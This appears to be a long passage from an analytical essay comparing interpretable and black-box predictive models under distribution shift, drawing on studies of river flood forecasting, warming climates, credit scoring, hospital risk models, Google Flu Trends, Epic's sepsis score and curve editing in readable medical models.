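Hydrologists have tested extrapolation on more data than most other scientists have, because they have decades of daily records from hundreds of rivers. Many use process models, which follow water through a simplified river basin. One of the best known, HBV, treats the basin as a set of connected buckets for snow, soil water and groundwater. Rain and melting snow fill the buckets, and water leaves each one in proportion to how much it holds. A typical version has 14 adjustable parameters, and a person can follow the whole calculation.

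The main alternative is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a year of weather data day by day and updates a memory of about a hundred numbers. Many hydrologists expected it to fail on floods outside the range of its training data because it contains no physics.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, compared an LSTM with the Sacramento model, a process model, on 498 river basins in the United States. They fitted both models only to years in which a river's largest flood was of a size expected at least once in five years, and tested them on years with bigger floods. They scored daily flow predictions by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always using the average flow. The median score was 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.66 for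 the Sacramento model. The Sacramento model's errors at the flood peaks also grew faster than the LSTM's as the floods became more extreme.

The US National Water Model, a much larger process model, scored 0.67 and was slightly better than the LSTM on floods expected once in 25 to 100 years. But its developers had calibrated it on data from 2009 to 2013, including large floods, and those years are part of the test period.

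*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 531 basins, compared an LSTM, HBV and a hybrid. In the hybrid, an LSTM continually adjusts the settings of 16 copies of HBV, whose average gives the flow. Across all test days, the median scores were 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. At flood peaks, the LSTM kept a slight lead for floods expected at least once every 25 years. For rarer floods, the three models performed about equally, and retraining the networks from new random starting points changed their ranking. For the rarest floods, the typical error was close to 60% for all three. As in the materials datasets, the black box had a clear lead on ordinary cases and little or none on the most unusual ones.

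These studies compare models fitted to unequal data. They trained the LSTM on all the basins at once but fitted the Sacramento model and HBV to one river at a time. A flood that breaks the record on a dry river can be routine on a wet one, so the LSTM may have been trained on similar floods elsewhere. Its training range is that of the whole collection, which is much wider than any single river's.

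However, the LSTM cannot predict flows above a fixed ceiling, no matter how much rain falls. Its last step multiplies each of its internal outputs, which always lie between −1 and 1, by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant, so the prediction can never exceed that constant plus the sum of the absolute weights. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 83.9 mm a day for their network (hydrologists express flow as a depth of water over the basin), and its highest prediction was 78.9 mm. In a group of basins in the Pacific Northwest where the LSTM did badly on the rarest floods, seven of the ten worst basins had floods above the ceiling.

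HBV has no upper limit on the flow it can predict, because all the water that enters its buckets must eventually leave, but it also underestimated the largest floods. In some basins the water ran off faster than the buckets could release it. In two Oregon basins the river carried more water than the recorded rainfall, perhaps because the records were too low or old snow was melting. HBV conserves water, so it cannot make up for rain missing from its input.

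Leaving the biggest floods out of the training data makes the ceiling lower than it would be in practice. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) therefore kept them in when they trained an LSTM on Swiss rivers for *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. Its ceiling was still only 73 mm a day, although the training data included a flow of 183. They then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with the heavier storms that engineers use to design flood defences. As the storms grew, the LSTM predicted that a smaller share of the rain would become river flow, but the hybrid did not. This was partly because of the ceiling and partly because the network's internal gates kept the extreme rain from entering its memory. More memory units and more varied training data reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it.

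On extreme rain, the LSTM behaves more like a tree ensemble than like the network in the river example, because its units level off instead of rising in a straight line. Both networks are equally hard to interpret, so interpretability does not explain the difference.

Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed, Differentiable hydrologic models for capturing unseen extreme events*, conclude that an interpretable structure can help a model generalise to unseen floods. They suggest that their hybrid underestimates peaks less than an LSTM because its HBV part conserves water and moves it between buckets by simple rules. But conserving water is not enough by itself. Frame and colleagues built an LSTM that must also conserve water, and to their surprise it did worse than the ordinary LSTM on the larger floods, with a median score of 0.77.

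### Warmer climates

Climate change takes a whole basin outside its past conditions, and there are now enough warm years to test models on real data. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1960–1990 data from 918 basins in Central Europe and tested them on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023.

| Model | Median score | Change in score from cold to warm period |
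|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

Bohl and colleagues say in the study's title that the hybrid generalises better, by which they mean that its accuracy changes less. The LSTM lost the most accuracy but was still the most accurate model in the warm period, about 0.2 ahead of HBV. In basins fed mainly by snow, all three models lost more accuracy than elsewhere, and their losses were similar.

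The ranking is different for a planner who wants to know how much flow will change. Observed mean flow fell by 4.6% to 9.4% between the periods, while the LSTM's predictions fell by 8.5% to 12.6%. HBV and the hybrid agreed well with the observed changes. A model can therefore predict daily flow best and still exaggerate the effect of warming.

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, offer an explanation for this kind of error. They studied what would happen in 212 basins around the Great Lakes if temperatures rose by 4 °C and rainfall stayed the same. The answer depends on how much more water the air could take up, which hydrologists estimate by formula. One formula uses only temperature, while the other also accounts for energy from sunlight and gives a smaller, more realistic increase under warming. The two formulas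 agree closely on past data.

Three process models predicted that mean flow would drop by 17% to 25% with the temperature formula, but only 6% to 9% with the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a drop of about 20% with either formula. It had the energy-based estimate as an input but relied on temperature, which had risen and fallen with evaporation in the past.

Temperature is a spurious proxy here, and training on more places did not fix the problem. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States predicted a drop in flow of about 25%. Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of those basins with nearly equal rainfall and found that a basin 4 °C warmer than its partner had about 20% less flow but also received about 9% more sunlight. The network had probably learned the combined effect of heat and sunlight as an effect of temperature alone, and a linear regression on temperature could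 have the same error.

No one has observations of a Great Lakes region 4 °C warmer, so this experiment tests whether predictions are plausible, not accurate. The Central European results make its conclusion more credible, because the LSTM also overestimated the loss of flow there in past years.

The process models did better because they include a rule that water evaporates according to the estimated demand of the air. The network had to learn this physical knowledge from data, so the process models' success does not show that readability makes a model robust. Wi and Steinschneider came close to separating the effects of physical knowledge and readability when they built an LSTM that conserves water and limits evaporation to that demand. It was still a black box, but its predicted losses closely followed those of the process models under both formulas. On rivers left out of training, it also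 predicted past flows better than process models whose settings came from other rivers.

The physical knowledge in a readable model may also be incomplete or wrong. With the temperature formula as input, the process models also overstated the loss. Their predictions for dry periods differed too. With the energy formula, HBV and a similar model called HYMOD mostly predicted that warming would raise the lowest flows, while the Sacramento model predicted that it would reduce them. A water manager who read all three models would still need to know which one describes dry ground correctly.

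## Deployed models followed over time and across sites

A bank's customers and a hospital's patients change a little every month, while the staff go on using the same model. These changes are seldom as far from past experience as a climate 4 °C warmer. To measure how much performance the model loses, researchers freeze it and apply it to each later month's cases, or to cases from another hospital. Most of the models in these studies were tested on old records replayed in order and never guided a real decision, but a few were in daily use.

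### A bank's loans from 1993 to 1997

Hand supported his case for simple classifiers with the records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year unsecured loans from a large British bank between January 1993 and November 1997. About 9% turned out to be bad customers. Hand fitted two models to 17 predictors: linear discriminant analysis, which classifies people by a weighted sum, and a decision tree. He trained both on every other customer among the first 5,000 and tested them on the customers in between, continuing with every other customer up to the 60,000th. He weighted the errors so that the two classes counted equally, so missing one bad customer counted as much as turning away about ten good ones.

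The tree had the lower cost at first, but its lead was fading by about the 40,000th customer. The bank cannot classify a customer as good until the 24 months are over, and it took on roughly 1,560 customers a month. By the time it knew how the first 5,000 loans had ended, it would have been considering about the 40,000th application, so the tree would have lost its advantage just as the bank could first use it.

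Every lender faces this delay, whatever model it uses. Refitting the model every few months, as lenders do, does not remove it, because the newest complete outcomes are always two years old. The rest of the evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset and one pair of models, and the 2,500 training customers included only about 220 bad ones, which is not many for growing a tree. Hand published smoothed curves without margins of error. They show the tree's lead shrinking, but they do not show that the simple rule was the better one to use.

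Hand also quotes Hoadley, a credit-scoring specialist, who advised modellers not to let any single variable dominate, since its relation to the outcome may change. This advice to spread the weight over many features counts against sparse models at least as much as against elaborate ones.

Friedman replied that an analyst who expects drift can penalise a modern method more heavily. In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) agreed that heavier penalties are a remedy and that older methods do not necessarily restrict a model by the right amount. But he argued that if the analyst cannot tell how much restriction the drift requires, there is no reason to expect the heavily penalised modern method to beat the older one.

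Taken alone, this argument favors neither simple nor complex models. Hand concludes that "simple is better" because analysts who do not suspect drift use standard tools with standard settings, which fit the source data closely. His claim is therefore about analysts' habits, which they could change without changing the type of model. He also admitted that a critic could design a more elaborate model to handle any example of drift he produced.

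Friedman thought that drift was more common in finance and consumer behaviour than in science and engineering, where the laws at work are more stable. Hand accepted that having different applications in mind might explain part of their disagreement. Another discussant, Gayler, reported that in credit scoring, lenders regularly try new methods but rarely adopt them, although a small gain in accuracy would be worth a great deal of money. Hand and Gayler both attributed this to problems such as drift. Lenders may also have kept the older methods because less experienced staff can maintain them, a consideration Hand himself mentions.

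### Hospitals over time

Hospital records allow larger tests, and researchers usually report discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk) separately from calibration. In the best-known study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict sudden kidney damage, using admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept ranking patients about as well as before, with an AUC of roughly 0.75 according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but they came to overpredict the risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the black boxes (the random forest and the neural network).

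Part of the cause was a fall in the injury rate from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. If this had been a pure label shift, the odds for any given record would have dropped by a fifth, and a patient with a stated risk of 20% would have had an actual risk of 16.5%. That error would have affected all seven models alike, so it cannot explain why two of them did better. Davis and colleagues found that the models' calibration diverged at times when the relation between predictors and outcome was changing. Contrary to what Hand's conjecture implies, these changes harmed the flexible models less than the others.

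Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also tested models that predict death within 30 days of admission, training them on patients from 2006 and testing them on patients from 2007 to 2013. The neural network stayed calibrated, while the other models drifted. This time the drift coincided with a change in the mix of patients. A straight line fitted to the old mix can predict poorly under such a covariate shift, as the example of y = x² showed.

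But one regression, which used a ridge penalty, drifted about as little as the random forest and less than the other regressions. So part of the difference came from the penalty rather than the type of model, much as Friedman would have predicted. Davis concludes that regression models need checking and updating more often than machine learning models.

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that regression did better on calibration but worse on discrimination. They used data from 227,087 heart operations at 42 British hospitals, where 2.76% of the patients died in hospital after surgery. They trained every model on the same 18 variables, using operations from 2012 to 2016, and tested the models month by month from January 2017 to March 2019. The table shows their fitted trends.

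| Model | AUC at the start | AUC after 27 months | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.010 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.018 |
| Logistic regression | 0.831 | 0.807 | 0.024 |
| Neural network | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.036 |

Logistic regression lost more discrimination than either tree ensemble but less than the neural network. It was the only model with no detectable decline in calibration, though the calibration differences were very small. The neural network's calibration error rose by about 0.14 percentage points over the period and ended about 0.04 points higher than logistic regression's.

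Dong and colleagues ranked the models by a composite of five measures. The trends fitted to all 27 months fall by almost the same amount, 0.018 to 0.019, for regression, the random forest and XGBoost. Comparing only the first quarter of 2017 with the first quarter of 2019 makes regression look more stable than XGBoost: its composite score fell by 0.021 and XGBoost's by 0.029. XGBoost still had the highest composite score at the end. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a reviewer objects that the composite reduces quite different qualities to one number whose meaning is hard to state. On this evidence the objection is fair, since which model drifted least depends on the measure used.

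The study also ranks EuroSCORE II, a published logistic regression that surgeons already use, far below the retrained models, but the size of that gap is almost certainly an artefact. By Dong and colleagues' figures, the average squared difference between EuroSCORE II's predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) was 0.186. It could hardly have exceeded 0.06, because the average predicted risk was about 3% and about 3% of the patients died. Presumably they rescaled the scores before the comparison. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, which covers the same operations, found an AUC of about 0.818 for EuroSCORE II and 0.834 for XGBoost, and no significant difference in calibration.

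The original EuroSCORE, a formula built on patients from late 1995, drifted badly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites figures from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, the formula predicted an average risk of death of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Any surgeon could read the formula, but reading it would not have shown them how fast results were improving.

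Newer black-box models learn from whole health records. In 2023, Guo and colleagues tested networks pre-trained, without any outcome to predict, on the coded records of up to 1.8 million patients. They fitted a logistic regression to each network's summary of a patient and compared it with a logistic regression on simple counts of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Five to nine years after the training period, the AUC had fallen by 3% on average for one type of pre-trained network and by 7% for the regression on counts. Both approaches ended in a logistic regression, so the smaller drop came from the network's summary of the patient.

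Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed transformers, a type of neural network, at two German hospitals with about 370,000 cases in total. The AUCs for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury did not differ significantly between years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, though calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. They did not test a simple model, so the study does not show whether one would have drifted more.

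Before training, however, clinicians had listed suspicious inputs for removal, such as laboratory tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. People can therefore remove some shortcuts from the data without being able to interpret the model.

### Other hospitals and another state

Moving a model to another hospital changes the patients, equipment and recording habits at once. Researchers have tested models for brain injury unusually thoroughly under this kind of change. In 2016, van der Ploeg, Nieboer and Steyerberg used 15 datasets with 11,026 patients to compare five types of model for predicting death within six months. They trained each type on every dataset in turn and tested the resulting model on the other 14. With the fullest set of predictors, logistic regression had the highest median AUC in the new datasets, at 0.757, followed by two black-box models, random forests at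 0.735 and support vector machines at 0.732.

Single decision trees did worst, with medians below 0.7. A small tree is at least as easy to follow as a weighted sum, so the ranking favors regression rather than readable models in general. The researchers also left every method on its default settings. A default forest or network may overfit a small dataset, which a regression with few predictors is unlikely to do.

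Gravesteijn and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020, described in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Predict the Prognosis of Patients*. They trained regressions and black boxes on 11,022 patients and then applied them to 1,554 more recent ones. The mean AUC for death was 0.82. Discrimination and calibration varied widely between study populations and much less between algorithms. *Predicting Outcome in Patients with Brain Injury*, a review that also covers stroke, likewise finds no advantage for machine learning. It suggests this may be because the usual predictors are clinicians' ratings on short scales, which leave little fine structure for a flexible model to find. Scans and genetic data might give a different result.

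For other conditions, the evidence on calibration is mixed. Researchers often report the calibration slope, which they get by regressing the outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predicted risks are too extreme, and above 1 they are too close together. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such comparisons for chronic diseases.

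- In a study of hospital readmission in Japan, with about 75,000 admissions to 38 hospitals, a lasso regression kept a slope near 1 in later years. Boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.
- In Colombia, a penalised regression that predicted emergency visits had a slope of 12.23 in the external test, against 1.2 for boosted trees. With a slope of 12, two patients whose stated odds differ by only 10% really differ by a factor of about three.
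- For heart failure patients in American intensive care, boosted trees transferred to a second database with a slope closer to 1 than logistic regression.

*Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms* (Lynam and colleagues, 2020), a British study, tested seven methods of telling type 1 from type 2 diabetes in young adults on new patients. The calibration slope was 0.90 for logistic regression, 0.98 for boosted trees, 0.995 for a neural network and 1.41 for a random forest. Alabi and colleagues read the forest's slope as a sign of overfitting, but overfitting normally makes predictions too extreme and pushes the slope below 1, so the forest's predictions seem to have been too moderate. The three methods with slopes closest to 1 were the neural network, boosted trees and a support vector machine (0.91), all black boxes, but the two furthest from 1,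 the forest and a nearest-neighbour method, are also hard to interpret.

In a study of readmission after a heart attack, discrimination and calibration favoured different models. *Development of Electronic Health Record–Based Prediction Models for 30-Day Readmission Risk* selected the lasso at the development site because its predicted risks matched the outcomes best. At a second site, the lasso's discrimination was poor. A random forest and boosted trees lost less discrimination there, but their calibration was very poor. Ridge regression had both poor discrimination and very poor calibration.

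The elastic net lost less discrimination than the lasso or ridge regression, although all three are weighted sums of the same general form. An analyst who had tested only one of them against the forest would have drawn a conclusion about "regression" that did not hold for the other two.

*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a recent study of thyroid cancer, shows that a model can rank patients well at a new site but estimate their risks poorly. Its random forest kept an AUC of nearly 0.90 at another centre, but its calibration slope was 0.304, which means that a tenfold difference in predicted odds between two patients corresponded to only about a twofold difference in their actual odds. The forest also overestimated risk overall, with 61 events occurring for every 100 it predicted.

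Such problems often go unmeasured. Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, reviewed 13 studies published since 2021 and found only two that formally assessed calibration. AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 on the developers' own data and from 0.58 to 0.87 on external data.

Bakhit and colleagues suggest that using few variables and recalibrating locally matter more for transfer than a complex architecture. Their own figures give little support to the claim about few variables. A random forest with 20 variables fell from 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.81 at other Chinese hospitals, while a boosted ensemble for American intensive care fell from 0.88 to 0.84 and 0.82. The studies also differ in their patients and definitions, so neither result is much evidence of how a smaller model would have performed in the same place.

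Outside medicine, Caroline Wang, Han, Patel and Rudin moved interpretable models for predicting re-offending between Broward County, Florida, and Kentucky in a 2022 study. Within each place, several of these models did about as well as black boxes and better than COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a short point score that courts in many parts of the United States use. Some of the new models fit into a small table, and others consist of a set of curves.

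The models did not perform well across locations, however, and the researchers advise training a separate model for each location and updating it over time. Rudin is the leading advocate of interpretable models, yet this conclusion counts against the hope that a short, readable rule captures a lasting pattern. A court that wants a readable model can still refit a small table to local records with little effort.

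### Differences that come with the type of model

An organisation that replaces a point score with a black box usually changes the features as well. EuroSCORE II uses 18 items, while the German networks drew on laboratory results, vital signs and doctors' notes. If the black box fails when the hospital replaces its laboratory system, the extra features may be the cause, and a regression on the same features might fail too.

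Dong and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same inputs. But those 18 variables were chosen for EuroSCORE II, a logistic regression, and the choice may have excluded information that only the flexible models could have used. Few studies compare models both on the same features and on the best features for each method, although the two comparisons address different practical questions.

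Model settings cause a similar difficulty. The ridge penalty in Davis's mortality models and the elastic net in the readmission study both changed the results among the regressions. A comparison of one regression with one forest therefore cannot show whether a difference comes from the model family or the settings.

The comparisons also test frozen models, whereas a careful user would update them. In the kidney example, subtracting 0.23 from every patient's log-odds would cancel the effect of a pure label shift from 7.7% to 6.2%. An analyst can estimate this one number from recent outcomes, and the correction works as well on a neural network as on a point score. A full refit, however, needs fewer new cases for a formula with 18 weights than for a large network, so a hospital might refit the formula more often. This would be an advantage for small models under drift, and a test of frozen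 models cannot detect it.

Using a model can also distort later measurements of its accuracy. Gayler pointed out that lenders manage accounts differently after accepting a customer. Hand made the more general point that when people act on a forecast of a bad outcome, their action can make the forecast wrong. Suppose a model correctly warns of 100 kidney injuries and doctors prevent 40 of them. Those 40 warnings then look like false alarms in the records. A model that doctors trust may therefore appear to deteriorate faster than one they ignore, and doctors may trust a model more because it is interpretable.

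A large number of patients does not make up for a small number of shifts. With 227,087 operations, Dong and colleagues could measure precisely how each model performed in Britain between 2017 and 2019, but that period covered only one sequence of changes, including sudden shifts in how urgent the operations were. Learning how the same models would perform through the next sequence requires data from more hospitals and more periods, rather than more patients from the same ones. The 15 brain-injury datasets are better in this respect than most of the larger studies.

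### Two simple formulas that outsiders could not read

Two well-known failures involve models that were simple in form but whose contents were not public, so we can use them to consider simplicity separately from inspection.

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Official figures took a week or two to appear, and Google wanted to anticipate them from people's searches. Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. It was a linear formula with one input,

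log-odds of a flu visit = a + b × log-odds of a flu search,

where a "flu search" was any search on a list of 45 queries. A program had chosen the 45 from 50 million candidates by how well they tracked the official figures. Google never published the list.

The formula has only two fitted numbers, but the procedure that produced it was extremely flexible. It chose among 50 million queries, many of which could correlate with flu by chance, so the class of candidate rules was huge in the sense that matters for the theorems on restricted models. Google's developers read the list of queries and removed those about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season.

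Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google revised it. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani (*Science*, 2014) counted overestimates in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search service, such as suggesting further searches, had altered what people typed. Outsiders could not check this against the 45 queries the model used.

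In 2022, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer compared Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single data point. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the most recent official figure. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was more accurate than Flu Trends. They present this as a success for simple, transparent rules in a changing world.

Both models were simple, however. The rule's main advantage was that it started afresh every week, so an error could not persist for long, whereas Flu Trends could remain too high for two years. Lazer and colleagues had already found that combining Google's estimates with the delayed official figures gave better predictions than either alone. The searches therefore contained useful information, and regular correction would have made much of it usable without anyone reading the queries.

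The second case is a sepsis score from Epic, a company whose record system many American hospitals use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score was a penalised logistic regression that Epic developed on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic kept the model's details confidential.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Some of the gap in AUC arose because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria, so the gap is an upper estimate of how much performance fell because of the move to a new hospital. Bakhit and colleagues found one independent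 evaluation of Epic's kidney-injury model, in which the AUC was 0.76, also below the company's figures.

The score was also sensitive to changes over time. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues recount that the alert rate of Epic's sepsis model more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the hospital had to shut the service down. The model's linear form did not protect it from a wave of patients whose fever and fast breathing had a different cause.

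In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic was revising the score to rely less on whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so that input partly reflects their suspicion. It also depends on each hospital's prescribing habits. Someone who had access to the formula and knew how wards work could have questioned the input before hospitals used the score.

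## Shortcuts found by reading a model, and what removing them did

In a pneumonia project in the 1990s, people who knew how hospital wards work read a model and caught a dangerous rule before any hospital relied on it. The researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also trained a rule-based model, which was less accurate but easy to read, and it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data.

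Doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the average patient. Asthma was therefore a spurious proxy for early intensive treatment. Using the model as planned would have broken this link, because asthmatic patients it rated as low-risk might have stayed at home without that treatment.

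The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team chose it because they could correct this by changing one weight.

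In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. They fitted a GAM with a curve for each of 46 features and ten extra terms for pairs of features. Its AUC on held-out patients was 0.858, slightly above a boosted ensemble (0.849), a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The readable model was therefore no less accurate on source data here, but it still learned the asthma shortcut.

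Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two levels. The level for patients with asthma was below zero, which lowered their predicted log-odds of death. Anyone who expects asthma to be dangerous can see the problem immediately. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it.

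Whether such a term is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care patients already receive, and the asthma term improves that forecast.

The case is good evidence that people can find a shortcut by reading a model. It is weaker evidence against using black boxes, because the team could have repaired a black box after finding the fault in the readable model. An analyst can fit a readable model to the same data just to check a network, though this reveals only the patterns that both models have learned.

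### Editing a curve

An analyst can repair the pneumonia model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose the term is −0.5 (an invented figure) and the other features of a patient with asthma imply a 10% risk of death. The original model predicts 6.3%. Setting the term to zero raises the prediction to 10%, and setting it to +0.5 raises it to 15.5%. Caruana and colleagues centre every curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average score unchanged.

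The relevant risk is the one asthmatic patients would face without special treatment. Few of them went without it, so the records cannot show which of the three predictions is right. The choice between zero and +0.5 therefore rests on medical judgement.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make such edits on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, set it to zero, or make it rise steadily while changing it as little as possible. The program recalculates accuracy after each edit, overall and for subgroups, and logs every step so that users can undo it.

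With a doctor's advice, the researchers used GAM Changer to set the asthma effect to zero. They also repaired the age curve, which fell so sharply after 100 that patients over that age received about the same score as people 30 years younger. They gave these patients the score of slightly younger patients instead. Accuracy on 5,000 training cases fell by 0.0004, or two patients.

This small loss does not measure the value of the edit, because the 5,000 cases come from the source. A shortcut predicts well there, so removing a real one should lower accuracy, as would a mistaken edit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a proper evaluation would follow edited models in their intended use, and they planned to do this with a sepsis model at a large hospital. Their only report of a benefit on new data comes from one of seven data scientists who tried the program. This person said that smoothing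 out small bumps and enforcing steady trends had made models more accurate in deployment.

The seven did not agree on what to edit. In a model of loan repayment, applicants with almost no debt scored worse than those with a little. Five of the seven found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of these five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another of the five kept the trend. So some edits reflect a policy choice rather than a belief about what will hold in the target distribution.

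*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes a method for editing an EBM that predicts lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. The method changes the curves of features whose physical effects are well understood, without retraining the model.

### Eighteen curves removed from an intensive-care model

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) provides the best measurement of how such edits perform on later data. The study used 15,589 stays at a German university hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected an EBM with 85 curves, five of which combined two features. The inspection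 took four hours, about three minutes per curve. They found problems with 33 curves and removed 18.

Five of the 18 curves concerned a blood-clotting test. The team noticed from the histograms beside the curves that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019. This changed what the values meant, so curves learned from earlier years would no longer hold. A reader with local knowledge should catch such a change, and the physicians first raised it during the inspection. They removed other curves because they contradicted medical knowledge or because nobody could tell what they meant.

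The table shows how successive versions did on the most recent data. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits rare outcomes. Guessing would score about 0.06 here.

| Version of the EBM | Curves | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 1,423 | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| The most important one-feature curves | 80 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same, plus five two-feature curves | 85 | 0.113 | 0.646 |
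| After the team removed 18 curves | 67 | 0.119 | 0.680 |

Hegselmann and colleagues take the improvement from the third row to the fourth as a sign of better generalisation. But the 18 curves they removed included all five two-feature curves, and leaving out only those five gives an equally high AUC (second row). Removing the other 13 as well lowered the PR-AUC from 0.130 to 0.119. Most of these differences are within the variation between training runs, which was about 0.02 for PR-AUC. The study does not report the effect of removing only the five clotting curves, which the team had the strongest reason to expect to fail.

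The inspection did correct one mistake of the automatic procedure, which had added the two-feature curves based on earlier data. The physicians removed these curves because they could not interpret them, not because they foresaw their poor performance. Banning two-feature curves would have had the same benefit. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested an EBM on an American database, but they retrained it there, so that result does not test the edits.

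### How a deleted feature comes back

Setting a feature's curve to zero is different from deleting the feature and retraining, because the retrained model can recover part of the lost effect through correlated features. The pneumonia data, for instance, include wheezing, which is common in asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves would change after such retraining.

Suppose that 10% of the patients have asthma, and that 60% of these patients wheeze, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that asthma has a weight of −0.5 in a linear model and wheezing has none. If the analyst deletes asthma and refits by least squares, the new weight on wheezing is the old weight on asthma multiplied by the covariance of the two features and divided by the variance of wheezing:

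−0.5 × 0.045 / 0.1275 = −0.18.

In the refitted model, wheezing lowers the predicted risk. Since 60% of wheezing patients do not have asthma, the model also underestimates the risk of people whom the original model scored correctly. Patients with asthma still score 0.09 lower than others on average, so 18% of the original effect has returned.

That share equals the R² from regressing the deleted feature on the remaining ones, so an analyst can calculate it before deleting anything and without outcome data. If the remaining features explain 90% of the deleted feature's variance, deleting it and refitting a linear model removes only 10% of its average effect.

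The asthma effect may have spread to correlated features even before the deletion. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.9. Ordinary regression and a neural network without regularisation gave the other feature almost no effect. A random forest wrongly gave it a considerable effect, and the elastic net and boosted trees gave it a smaller one. A network trained with dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off units, had a similar error. An EBM consists of boosted trees, so zeroing its asthma curve may leave some of the asthma effect in the curve for wheezing.

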